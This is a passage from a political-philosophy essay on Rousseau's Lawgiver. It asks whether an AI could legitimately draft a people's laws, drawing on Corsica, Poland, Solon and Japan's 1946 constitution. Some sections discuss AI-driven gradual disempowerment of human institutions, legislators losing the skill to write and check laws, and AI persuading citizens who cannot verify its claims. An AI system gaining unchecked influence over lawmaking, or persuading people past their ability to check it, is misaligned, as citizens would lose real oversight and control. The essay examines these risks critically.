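A trial period gives evidence about the law itself. One region could adopt new rules for hospitals or schools for five years while the others keep the old ones. Trials work badly for laws whose costs or benefits come late, since five years under a pension formula give little evidence of its effects in the thirtieth. People also behave differently under a rule they expect to end. The paradox of founding applies to trials too. The farmers' water law may look like a failure in its first summer, when nobody trusts the neighbours,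 and a success in its tenth. After a short trial, people would reject some of the laws that do most to improve them.

An expiry date makes a law lapse unless the people adopt it again, so someone has to look at a law that might otherwise survive because nobody thought about it. Honig similarly proposes that a democracy should regularly open its laws to amendment, expansion or repeal, because law helps to form the people who are supposed to have willed it.

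Expiry has its own drawbacks. It creates a deadline, which strengthens the agenda setter unless the previous law comes back into force when a renewal fails. A parliament with hundreds of renewals a year will also approve most of them without much thought.

Thirty years after a pension law takes effect, the citizens who vote on its renewal will know far more about it than those who first adopted it. They will also have planned their working lives around it, and many will have formed their idea of a fair pension from it.

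## Remaking a people, and leaving it

People who vote for a pension law change somewhat as they plan their working lives around it. Most lawmakers treat that change as a side effect, but for the Lawgiver it is the main task. Rousseau writes that anyone who takes it on should feel capable of "changing human nature".

### Taking away a person's own resources

Rousseau thinks each person is by nature "a complete and solitary whole" who can live by his own strength. The Lawgiver has to make him part of something larger by taking away his own resources and giving him new ones that he can use only with other people's help. The more completely the old resources disappear, the greater the new ones are and the longer the institutions last. Legislation is perfect when each citizen "can do nothing without the rest" and their combined strength at least equals the sum of their separate strengths.

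Suppose eight fishermen each catch enough from the shore to feed a family. If they give up their lines and build a boat that needs eight rowers, they will all eat better, but none of them can fish alone any longer, and a man who falls out with the other seven goes hungry. Rousseau still counts this as freedom, because he wants each citizen to depend heavily on the city but on no other individual. No fisherman can give another orders as long as all eight make the boat's rules together.

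Statutes are only part of how the Lawgiver remakes a people. Besides constitutional, civil and criminal law, Rousseau describes a fourth kind, made up of morality, custom and public opinion, which he calls the real constitution of the state. The great Lawgiver attends to it "in secret, though he seems to confine himself to particular regulations". So citizens may vote for a rule about festivals or dowries without knowing that its purpose is to change what they care about.

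### The totalitarian charge

The historian J. L. Talmon, in *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), traced dictatorship in the people's name back to Rousseau, among others. He argued that if the general will is a truth that exists before anyone votes, leaders who believe they know it can reshape citizens until they vote for it. Lester Crocker, a scholar of the French Enlightenment, was more concerned with Rousseau's methods. The tutor in *Émile* arranges what his pupil sees and hears so that the boy wants what the tutor wants and still feels free. Crocker saw the Lawgiver as doing much the same to a whole people.

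The usual defence of remaking a people is that every institution shapes the people in it. Schools teach children to wait their turn, and jury service teaches adults to listen to evidence. A country that never had a Lawgiver still has a character, formed by landlords, churches and advertisers whom nobody elected. On this view, a deliberate plan that people can vote on is better than accidental influences outside their control.

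This answers Talmon better than it answers Crocker, because citizens can reject a school curriculum they have read but not a purpose that the Lawgiver keeps to himself. It also justifies forming people only in part. A pupil has parents and friends from outside the school, and they may help him criticise it later. Rousseau's perfect citizen has nothing left of his own, so it is much harder for him to disagree. Like a fisherman who hates the boat's rules but needs the boat, he depends on the community even when he objects to it.

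### The architect and the ground

Rousseau limits the Lawgiver's ambition. Just as an architect tests the ground before putting up a large building, a wise Lawgiver first asks whether a people can bear the laws he has in mind. According to Rousseau, Plato refused to write laws for the Arcadians and the Cyrenaeans because both peoples were rich and would not have put up with equality.

Rousseau thinks a Lawgiver can come too late or too early. Most peoples are docile only in their youth, and once their customs have set, they resist reform like patients who rave at the sight of the doctor. His example of coming too early is Peter the Great, who tried to civilise the Russians before they were ready and wanted to make Germans or Englishmen of them "when he ought to have been making Russians". Rousseau also wrongly predicted that the Tartars would conquer Russia and then the rest of Europe, which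 suggests that he was not a reliable judge of a nation's prospects.

The laws must also suit the place. All good legislation aims at liberty and equality, but a crowded people on poor soil should turn to crafts, and a people with a long, easy coastline should turn to the sea. If the Lawgiver chooses an aim that doesn't fit, the laws gradually lose their influence and the state remains in turmoil until it changes or collapses. The ideal people would already have some common bond but no deep-rooted customs. It would be neither rich nor poor, and would combine "the consistency of an ancient people with the docility of a new one". Rousseau admits that such a people is rare, which he says is why so few states have good constitutions.

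An AI could study a people more thoroughly than any human Lawgiver, since it could read a country's court records, household surveys and local newspapers. But those records show how people behave under the laws they already have. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to economic forecasting in 1976, when he argued that a new policy changes the behaviour the forecast relies on. The objection is especially strong against a Lawgiver, who intends to change behaviour. The AI that Koster and colleagues trained in 2022 could predict how players would respond to a rule over ten rounds, but it could not learn what they would be like if they had grown up under that rule.

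### Corsica

Rousseau twice tried the lawgiver's work himself. *The Social Contract* names Corsica, then fighting for independence from Genoa, as the one country in Europe still fit to receive laws. In 1764 a Corsican envoy invited Rousseau to help write them. He drafted his *Constitutional Project for Corsica* in 1765 but never finished it. A review in La Vie des idées describes it as a dossier containing a preamble, a plan of government and notebooks.

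Rousseau writes that shrewd men fit the government to the nation, but that it is far better "to shape the nation to fit the government". This nearly reverses the architect's advice, though he thinks the Corsicans are unusually well suited to it because they have few institutions to destroy.

Rousseau's main tool is land. Every Corsican aged twenty or over would swear an oath and become a citizen. Younger people would begin as "aspirants", become "patriots" once they had married and owned some property, and become citizens once they had two living children, a house and enough land to live on. "Everyone should make a living, and no one should grow rich", he writes. Corsicans could pay their taxes in produce or labour, and public registers would match one district's surplus with another's shortage, so people would hardly need money.

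In effect, the plan takes away the independence that comes from money and makes Corsicans' status depend entirely on land, family and neighbours. Rousseau wants them to love this way of life so much that it becomes their only idea of happiness. But he expects that if the constitution succeeds, the population will outgrow the land, and Corsica will then need industry and a different form of government.

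### What Rousseau softened for Poland

Rousseau's *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, which he completed in 1772 at the request of Count Wielhorski, is much more cautious. Poland was a large, old state with its own constitution. Hill explains the difference by distinguishing founding, which could give Corsica a new way of life, from re-founding, which in Poland could only build on the existing one.

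Rousseau says that good institutions for Poland "can only be the work of Poles", or of somebody who has studied the nation at first hand. A foreigner, he thinks, can offer little more than general observations. He warns the Poles not to despise the constitution that made them what they are. "Never shake the machine too brusquely", he writes, and he advises them to leave most officials in their posts and apply the new rules as posts fall vacant.

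He also accepts arrangements he had condemned. Poland was too large to assemble its whole people, so elected deputies would pass the laws. Their local assemblies would give them written instructions and could punish them for ignoring these. Rousseau tells the nobles that their serfs are human beings like themselves, but he advises them not to free the serfs' bodies until they have "freed their souls". He uses the paradox of founding to justify delay, and the serfs' masters would decide when it should end.

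Rousseau's attitude to deception changed most. In *The Social Contract*, he let founders credit the gods with their own wisdom and work on public opinion in secret. When somebody later suggested schemes for "surprising and, in a sense, deceiving the nation" about the reforms, he replied that he had no taste for them and that the reformers should reveal the whole plan.

He remained just as committed to forming citizens. He thought an infant should see the fatherland when it first opens its eyes, and see nothing else until death. Children should play together in public, never alone as they please. Adults should have national festivals, national dress and games found in no other country.

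Furnal argues in *Rousseau's Practical Philosophy* that both plans nevertheless depend more on changing institutions than on producing perfect citizens. Poles would stay as ambitious as before, but public service would be the only way to satisfy ambition, because nobody could rise to a higher grade of office without earning public approval in the one below. It would not matter whether an official loved his country or only wanted applause. This reading fits Rousseau's proposals for public office better than those for schools.

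No one ever tried either plan. France took control of Corsica in 1768, and Russia, Prussia and Austria began to divide Poland in 1772.

### How Lycurgus and Solon left

Since the Lawgiver's office has no place in the finished constitution, he should have nothing to do once the laws are in force. The Greek biographer Plutarch, whom Rousseau had read since childhood, tells of two lawgivers who went further and left the country.

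Lycurgus told the Spartans that he had to consult the oracle at Delphi, and made them swear to keep his laws unchanged until he returned. When the oracle approved the laws, he sent its answer home and starved himself to death so that the oath would never expire. Solon, who reformed Athens in the early sixth century BC, made his laws binding for a hundred years. People came to him every day to praise a law, criticise it, ask what it meant or suggest a change. He got permission to travel for ten years, and hoped that the Athenians would be used to the laws by the time he came back.

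Lycurgus's departure bound the Spartans to keep his laws unchanged for ever, although Rousseau holds that a people can always change its laws, even good ones. After Solon left, the Athenians interpreted his laws themselves, in courts of ordinary citizens. But when he returned, Athens had split into factions, and Peisistratus soon made himself tyrant.

Furnal thinks Solon is the better guide to Rousseau's practical politics. When asked whether he had given the Athenians the best possible laws, Solon answered, "The best they could receive". Rousseau holds up this approach as a model in a letter to the philosopher d'Alembert, where he says that any sensible person can think of good laws, but it is hard to find laws that a particular people will keep.

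### A drafter that stays

An AI drafter does not need to leave. It could answer every Athenian's question at the same time, revise the law that afternoon, and write laws for a hundred countries in the same week.

Those laws might be much alike. Kolt expects companies to build most legal agents on a handful of base models, and warns of a "legal monoculture". Each base model's leanings and mistakes would then show up in the laws of many countries, whereas Peter the Great's mistake affected only one. But common rules help trade, and human drafters already copy from their neighbours, often for lack of time. An AI with plenty of time could fit a fishing law to each harbour, but somebody would have to ask it to, and be able to tell a law that fits from a standard text with the place names changed.

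Kolt adds that the same base model could help one agent write a statute and another decide cases under it. When Solon left Athens, other people had to interpret his laws. If a court relies on the model that drafted a law, the drafter continues to influence how that law is interpreted.

Constant revision would create a different problem. Kolt worries that AI could produce new rules so quickly that nobody would know what the law was at a given time. Rousseau complained that Poland passed a law against each abuse, and each law led to new abuses, until there were so many laws that none had any force. A superhuman drafter might avoid the new abuses and still do harm, because customs take time to grow. If it adjusted the pension formula every three months, a woman who started work at 30 would live under 148 versions before she retired at 67. Each might be slightly better than the last, but she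 couldn't plan her savings around any of them.

### Forgetting how to write laws

A people that relies on a permanent drafter may also forget how to do without one. Ryan Calo told NPR in December 2026 that too much reliance on AI could cause a "de-skilling" of lawmakers, who might never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese feared that lawmakers would stop thinking problems through and "abdicate to AI tools". Neither offered measurements, but their predictions are plausible because drafters often discover what a policy means only when they have to choose the words for it.

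Lawmakers who lose the ability to write laws may lose the ability to judge them too, because checking a draft law takes much of the same knowledge as writing one. They could not then write a rival draft, and would have to ask the AI whether their own amendments worked. Most people no longer do long division and have lost little by it, but anyone can check one calculator with another.

This resembles the change that Rousseau wanted the Lawgiver to make, because lawmakers lose resources of their own and gain greater ones that they can't use without help. But Rousseau wanted citizens to depend on one another, while these lawmakers would depend on a company that could raise its prices, replace the model or withdraw it. Rousseau told the Corsicans that nobody who depends on others and has no resources of his own can be free.

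### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry to a whole society. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. States and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can strike, emigrate or refuse an order. As AI takes over their work, the government has less reason to listen to them, and they have fewer ways to make it listen. Each step can be sensible in itself, since an office that hands work to AI will often do better than one that doesn't. Kolt calls the legal form of this "legal disempowerment", and quotes Kulveit and colleagues' warning that law could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans".

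It might begin in a legislature when overworked aides let AI draft bills. Members keep every vote throughout, but as the bills get longer, they use AI to summarise them, and lobbyists use AI to find the clauses that matter to their clients. Judges then use AI to interpret the resulting laws.

How worrying this is depends on whether formal power is enough to protect people. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments court them because they vote. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, although younger people staff and pay for the system in which pensioners vote. Countries that rely on oil revenue need few taxpayers, and many are undemocratic, which fits the argument, but political scientists disagree about how far oil is the cause.

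### Calling the people back

Rousseau's own safeguard is to have the people meet regularly. In Book III, chapter 13, of *The Social Contract* he says that a people must not only approve a body of laws once but also hold assemblies on fixed dates, which nobody can cancel or postpone and which need no summons. The stronger the government, the more often the people should meet. In chapter 18 he says that these assemblies help expose a usurper, because a government that prevents a meeting required by law openly declares itself the enemy of the state.

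A regular vote on whether to keep an AI drafter would mean little, though, if the people had no other way to get laws written, just as a town with only one doctor would always vote to keep him. The assemblies therefore protect a people only if it has kept some skill in drafting laws.

A limited commission could help preserve that skill. A state would have an AI draft one law and then stop using it on that subject for ten years, the length of Solon's travels. The commission would have to end on a fixed date even if the draft was unfinished, or the state would repeat Rome's mistake with the decemvirs. During the ten years, legislators, judges and officials would interpret and amend the law themselves, much as airline pilots stay in practice by landing some flights by hand. The drawback is that a fault the AI could have fixed in an afternoon might do damage for years.

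This is a serious drawback, because good laws need revision. If nobody adjusts a tax threshold for inflation, the tax gets heavier every year without a vote. Furnal argues that Rousseau himself expected adaptable laws to outlast unchangeable ones, and Rousseau wrote his plan for Corsica on the assumption that its success would make it out of date.

A state could let the AI revise laws and still decide who starts a revision. It might let the AI update tax thresholds every year by a published rule, but redraft more fundamental laws only when the assembly asks. Legislators would then have to notice when a law was causing problems, and they would learn this mostly from people like the roofer, who can tell them that he won't be able to keep roofing until he is 67.

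## Whether an AI could hold the Lawgiver's office legitimately

A state that gives an AI a limited commission and keeps the right to amend its work has copied the outward form of Rousseau's office. Citizens, including those who voted no, could still ask why they should obey the laws that come out of it. The case for saying that they should runs as follows:

1. A law binds a people if the people freely enacts it.
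2. Enactment authorises a text, whoever wrote it.
3. The drafter has no power over the people or over the vote.
4. The people can understand the draft and can reject it.
5. Nobody wins the people's assent by deceit or false authority.
6. So an AI may draft a people's fundamental laws, and the draft binds them once they enact it.

The claims about enactment concern law in general, so whether they are true doesn't depend on whether the drafter is human. The claims about power, understanding and honest assent may be true in some countries and false in others. The argument can therefore show at most that an AI could hold the Lawgiver's office legitimately under certain conditions.

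An AI that drafts laws has no vote and no office, but it gains power over the result if it writes the only proposal, and more if rejecting that proposal would leave the people badly off. Citizens can read a draft and find faults that show up in particular cases, but they can't check a superhuman drafter's forecasts. An AI could win assent with one honest, published argument. But chatbots also persuade people who can't check their claims, and officials can present their own choices as the AI's.

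### What a free vote can make binding

Majorities sometimes freely enact unjust laws. Rousseau thinks the form of law prevents most of this, because each voter "necessarily submits to the conditions he imposes on others". But the same law can burden some people much more than others. If a town forbade everyone to be on the street before five in the morning, its bakers would be out of work, while most voters would be unaffected.

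Habermas (1999), after whom the Habermas Machine is named, offers a better limit. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he argues that individual rights and self-government presuppose each other. Citizens can't make law together unless the law already protects them as separate persons, and nobody knows what equal protection requires until the people affected have argued in public about their own needs. On this view, a majority can't take away the bakers' right to speak and vote and still call the result self-government. It could pass the curfew, but only after the bakers had a chance to explain how it would hurt them.

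Some people bound by a law never voted for it, such as a woman of twenty living under an eighty-year-old constitution. Rousseau argues, in the chapter *The Death of the Body Politic*, that the sovereign constantly confirms the laws it could repeal but doesn't. A founding vote therefore only starts a law's authority, which lasts as long as the people can repeal the law. If a charter drafted by an AI contained a clause that nobody could amend, that clause would stop binding people even if every voter had once approved it.

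An AI also cannot replace the vote by predicting it. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will takes form only through the procedures that express it. They would treat an AI's summary of public opinion as a compass that suggests a direction, never as a binding decision.

These limits qualify the claim that free enactment makes a law binding, but they apply to human drafters just as much.

### Accepting a law and authoring it

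The claim that enactment authorises a text, whoever wrote it, is more controversial. Rousseau thought people stayed free by making their own laws, and approving a text somebody else wrote may fall short of that.

Habermas holds that people are free under the law only if they can see themselves as having made the rules they must obey. His test is that "only those norms are valid to which all persons possibly affected could agree" in rational discussion. The discussion has to be public, sincere and open to everyone, with no pressure except that of the better argument. A majority vote then turns the discussion into a decision. If nobody has discussed the text, the vote lacks what makes it worth respecting.

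Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies a similar idea to AI. Abiri argues that people accept a law when they regard it as their own work, done through "institutions that speak for them", and that good results don't make them see it that way. Social media let far more people publish, but the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions and gives reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can help justify how a company moderates speech, but not its power to do so.

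Habermas uses "legitimate" for a law that deserves recognition, while Abiri uses it for a power that the people subject to it widely believe is rightful. Abiri's claim is therefore easier to test, but people can believe a power is rightful even when it gives them no choice. Abiri cites survey research in China which found that putting online censorship into legal form was enough to raise its perceived legitimacy. So Abiri's account helps to predict whether the public would resent an AI's draft, which matters to a government that wants people to comply, but it doesn't show that the draft lacks authority.

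A person can be the author of a document, in the sense that matters here, without composing its words. If a solicitor writes a woman's will, mostly from a standard form, it is still her will because she told him what she wanted, read the result, could have had any line changed and signed it freely. If he had brought her a finished will and told her to sign it or die without one, her signature might be valid, but we would hesitate to say that the document expressed her wishes.

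Peoples also adopt other peoples' laws. In 1776 Virginia's revolutionary convention declared that English common law would stay in force, even though Virginia was at war with England. This did not keep Virginians under English rule. And if laws were legitimate only when citizens or their deputies composed them, few modern statutes would qualify, since staff and lobbyists write so many of them.

Habermas and Abiri can both accept a text from outside if the people argue about it in public and have real control over its final content. This seems right, so the claim that a vote authorises a text, whoever wrote it, holds only if the people could have changed the text. A superhuman AI could meet this condition, but not if it offered an excellent constitution and let nobody change it.

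Rost also argues that a superintelligent governor stands outside human communication, so its rules can't come from discussion among equals. This objection is serious for an AI that makes rules, but much less serious for one that drafts them. Citizens can debate whether to adopt a draft even if its source can't join the debate, as they can with a passage from an old statute book.

A more ambitious remedy would in effect make citizens lawgivers to the AI before it drafts laws for them. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) starts from Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, and proposes that the public write the list. Developers would have to use it in training every leading model that operates in the country. This would give citizens some say over leanings that now come from the company. They would still need to vote on each draft, because a principle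 such as "treat people fairly" leaves almost everything about a pension law open.

### Experts, bosses and masters

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he discusses the argument that economists should have more votes because they know more about policy. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right gave people a right to rule, he says, we would have to decide whether the Catholics are right before we knew whether they could govern everyone else. In his view, expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are wrong about other things, could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any such claim would meet this standard.

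Rousseau's division of roles respects Estlund's point, since the Lawgiver has no authority over citizens even if he is right about everything. But a state that gave one AI the sole right to propose laws, on the ground that it knows best, would give it some of that authority, and the arrangement would probably fail Estlund's test. Estlund observes that even after researchers allow for known biases, such as those of class and race, it is reasonable to suspect that others remain. Citizens could reasonably have the same suspicion about a model that had passed every available test for partiality to its maker.

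Rost sets three other theories of authority against a superintelligence that governs. They give different results when the superintelligence only drafts.

Joseph Raz's "service conception" gives the most support to expert rule. On this view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Walkers caught in fog do better to obey a mountain guide than to trust their own sense of direction, and they needn't understand the guide's reasoning if they know his record. Similarly, a superhuman AI might have authority over a pension formula without any vote. Rost points out that Raz's theory applies only where people can judge the record for themselves, and it is doubtful that they can when the authority's mind is so unlike theirs. Raz also thought that on some matters it is better for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.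 Choosing a people's fundamental laws seems to be one of these matters, and if so, Raz's view is fairly close to Rousseau's.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and that its defenders owe everyone reasons that everyone can follow. He called this public reason. An AI that governed by reasoning too complex for people to follow would fail Rawls's test. An AI's draft might pass it, because the citizens who support the draft have to give each other reasons, and those reasons needn't be the AI's. One check is whether a supporter can defend each article without mentioning that an AI recommended it. She can easily do that for a limit on the president's term. To defend a contribution rate of 18 per cent instead of 17, she has to appeal to a forecast, but she would have to do the same if human actuaries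 had made the forecast.

Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. People are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it, as when a slave has a kind master. By this standard, citizens must be able to use their right to vote no, not just have it. An AI that can't enact laws can't interfere with anyone directly. But if a country had lost its own drafters and hundreds of its laws were about to expire, the company that ran the AI could ask for a great deal before letting it write the replacements, and the citizens would not dare to use their right to refuse.

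### A harsher verdict from Rousseau's own principles

Chung and Schiff are more pessimistic when they apply Rousseau to AI. They write that legitimacy can come from correct procedure, moral substance, or recognition by the people subject to a power, and they argue that recognition is fundamental for Rousseau. In their example of a failure, officials build environmental policy into an algorithm without public input and defend the policy as serving the common good.

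They take from Rousseau a demand for participation, through citizens' assemblies and public workshops on how algorithms should decide. They don't think this is enough without the other theories they examine. For instance, they take from Hobbes the principle that a named person must be legally accountable for each system, and from Locke that decisions affecting rights must be reversible.

Their verdict is sound for rules that citizens never see. It doesn't settle the Lawgiver's case, which they don't discuss, because a text that citizens can read, amend and reject is hardly hidden. They also overstate Rousseau's view when they say he rejects tacit consent as a basis for legitimacy. He accepts silence as consent when the people are free to object. Whether silence counts as consent matters a good deal, as the history of Japan's constitution shows.

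### Japan's American constitution

After the Second World War, Allied forces under General Douglas MacArthur occupied Japan. On 4 February 1946, Brigadier General Courtney Whitney ordered the staff of the Government Section at MacArthur's headquarters to write a constitution "in absolute secrecy", according to the National Diet Library's *3-14 GHQ Original Draft*. The staff worked in eight committees, and *Six Days to Reinvent Japan* (Gibney 1996) describes them as a group of young Americans. They finished the 92 articles on 12 February and gave them to the Japanese government the next day. The government decided on 22 February, in effect, to accept the draft, three days before the cabinet meeting at which the National Diet Library records that ministers received the full text.

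The draft then went through what looked much like ratification. In April the Japanese elected a new House of Representatives, and women could vote. The Emperor ordered the bill, which would make the people sovereign, submitted to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Members debated it for months and made changes. They added a phrase to Article 9, which renounces war, that some readers later took to permit armed forces for self-defence. The House of Representatives approved the bill by 421 votes to 8 in August, and approved the final text in October with five members against.

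MacArthur had said that Japan must adopt the constitution in a way that showed it "affirmatively expresses the free will of the Japanese people". But the National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* also describes how the Far Eastern Commission, an Allied body, set basic principles for the constitution while the Diet was debating it, and how MacArthur's headquarters had the government revise the draft to match them. The upper house added a clause about civilians because headquarters asked for it. Occupation censors kept the American role out of the press, and *The Constitution of Japan, 1946*, begins "We, the Japanese people". Its founders credited their own work to the people, much as Rousseau's founders credited their own wisdom to the gods.

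The founding of Japan's constitution does badly on the five premises. The drafters had an army in the country, which gave them extensive command over men. The Diet could change the text only within limits that the occupiers set, and probably couldn't have rejected it. The public didn't know who had written it. If legitimacy depended only on the founding vote, the constitution would have very little.

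The occupation ended in 1952, however, and the Japanese have never amended the constitution. If a people confirms the laws that it could repeal but doesn't, the Japanese have been confirming this one for more than seventy years. The weak point in this argument is that they may not have been able to change it. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house and then a majority in a referendum, so just over a third of either house can block one even if most voters want it.

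Public opinion suggests that the high threshold is not the whole explanation. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, reports that voters broadly support the country's defence build-up but differ from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party on the need to amend Article 9. That is better evidence of consent than silence alone, though the consent is strange. Article 9 forbids Japan to maintain "land, sea, and air forces", yet Japan has them, so voters seem to accept both the article and a practice that is hard to reconcile with its words.

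The argument over who wrote the text hasn't ended either. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi calls for a revision that the Japanese people themselves initiate, and wants a proposal "in sight" by early 2027, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). Tsuneo Kitamura, a lawmaker from Takaichi's party, told a parliamentary commission in November 2026 that it was "extremely abnormal" that nobody had yet consulted the people on whether to revise the constitution. The day before, on the eightieth anniversary of its promulgation, about 14,000 people had gathered outside the Diet to defend it. That figure comes from *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), published by Xinhua, the news agency of the Chinese state, which has its own reasons to oppose Japanese rearmament.

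Takaichi's appeal supports Abiri's claim that people care who made their laws, since foreign authorship is still a usable grievance after eighty years. But the protesters were defending an American draft as their own. Although its origin had not changed, the drafters had gone home, and the Japanese had argued about the text, lived under it and kept it through dozens of free elections. A constitution that an AI drafted and a people first accepted under pressure might gain authority in the same way, provided the AI had no control over later amendments.

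### One charter, two votes

Japan's case involves a lost war and a foreign army, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the procedure. This is easier in an invented case. Suppose a harbour town with 8,000 voters needs a new charter, the document that sets up its council and limits what its officials may do. The council asks an AI to write it, and the AI produces sixty clear articles, better than anything the town could have written itself. Article 22 allows the town manager to lease any town land for up to thirty years.

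Suppose the council publishes the draft three weeks before the vote and accepts no changes. The old charter expires at the end of the year, and the county will run the town if it has no new charter by then. Residents can question the AI in private. Seventy-one per cent vote yes. In the spring, the owners of small boats discover that the public slipway counts as town land and that the manager has leased it to a marina.

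Suppose instead that the old charter stays in force until the residents replace it. The council asks another company's AI for a rival draft, and a retired town clerk writes a third with her neighbours. For three months, anyone who collects fifty signatures can propose an amendment, and the town votes on each one before it votes on the whole charter. A woman who repairs boats reads article 22 and asks at a public meeting whether it covers the slipway. The AI answers that it does. The town amends the article to require a residents' vote on any lease of the waterfront, and makes two smaller changes to other articles. The charter passes with 58 per cent of the vote and 57 of the AI's articles intact.

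The charter passed by open vote has the better claim to obedience, though it won fewer votes. Nobody lied to the residents in either case, and the AI never held any office. But in the closed vote, the threat of county rule was much of the reason residents voted yes, and the boat owners could vote against article 22 only by voting against the other 59 as well. In the open vote, a resident who disliked the charter could put her case to her neighbours and try to change the text. If she lost, she could live under the new charter knowing that most of them had heard her and disagreed.

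The case is less clear if nobody in the open vote had proposed an amendment, because the town would have adopted the AI's sixty articles unchanged, as in the closed vote. The open charter would still have more authority, for the same reason that an old law has more when the people could have repealed it but did not. The residents would have kept article 22 when they could easily have changed it. They might regret that in the spring, but it would be their own mistake, and they could correct it without anyone's permission.

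Even the open vote doesn't give every article the same standing. Article 48 fixes how much the town must save each year to replace its sea wall, and the figure depends on the AI's forecast of storms in the 2060s. Residents can understand the article, argue over who should pay and vote it down, but they can't tell whether the figure is right. The rival AI's draft contains nearly the same figure, but that may be because both systems learned from the same records. The AI has held the Lawgiver's office legitimately for the articles residents could judge, including those on the council and the slipway. They have taken its word on the sea wall, so it would be sensible to adopt that article for only ten years.
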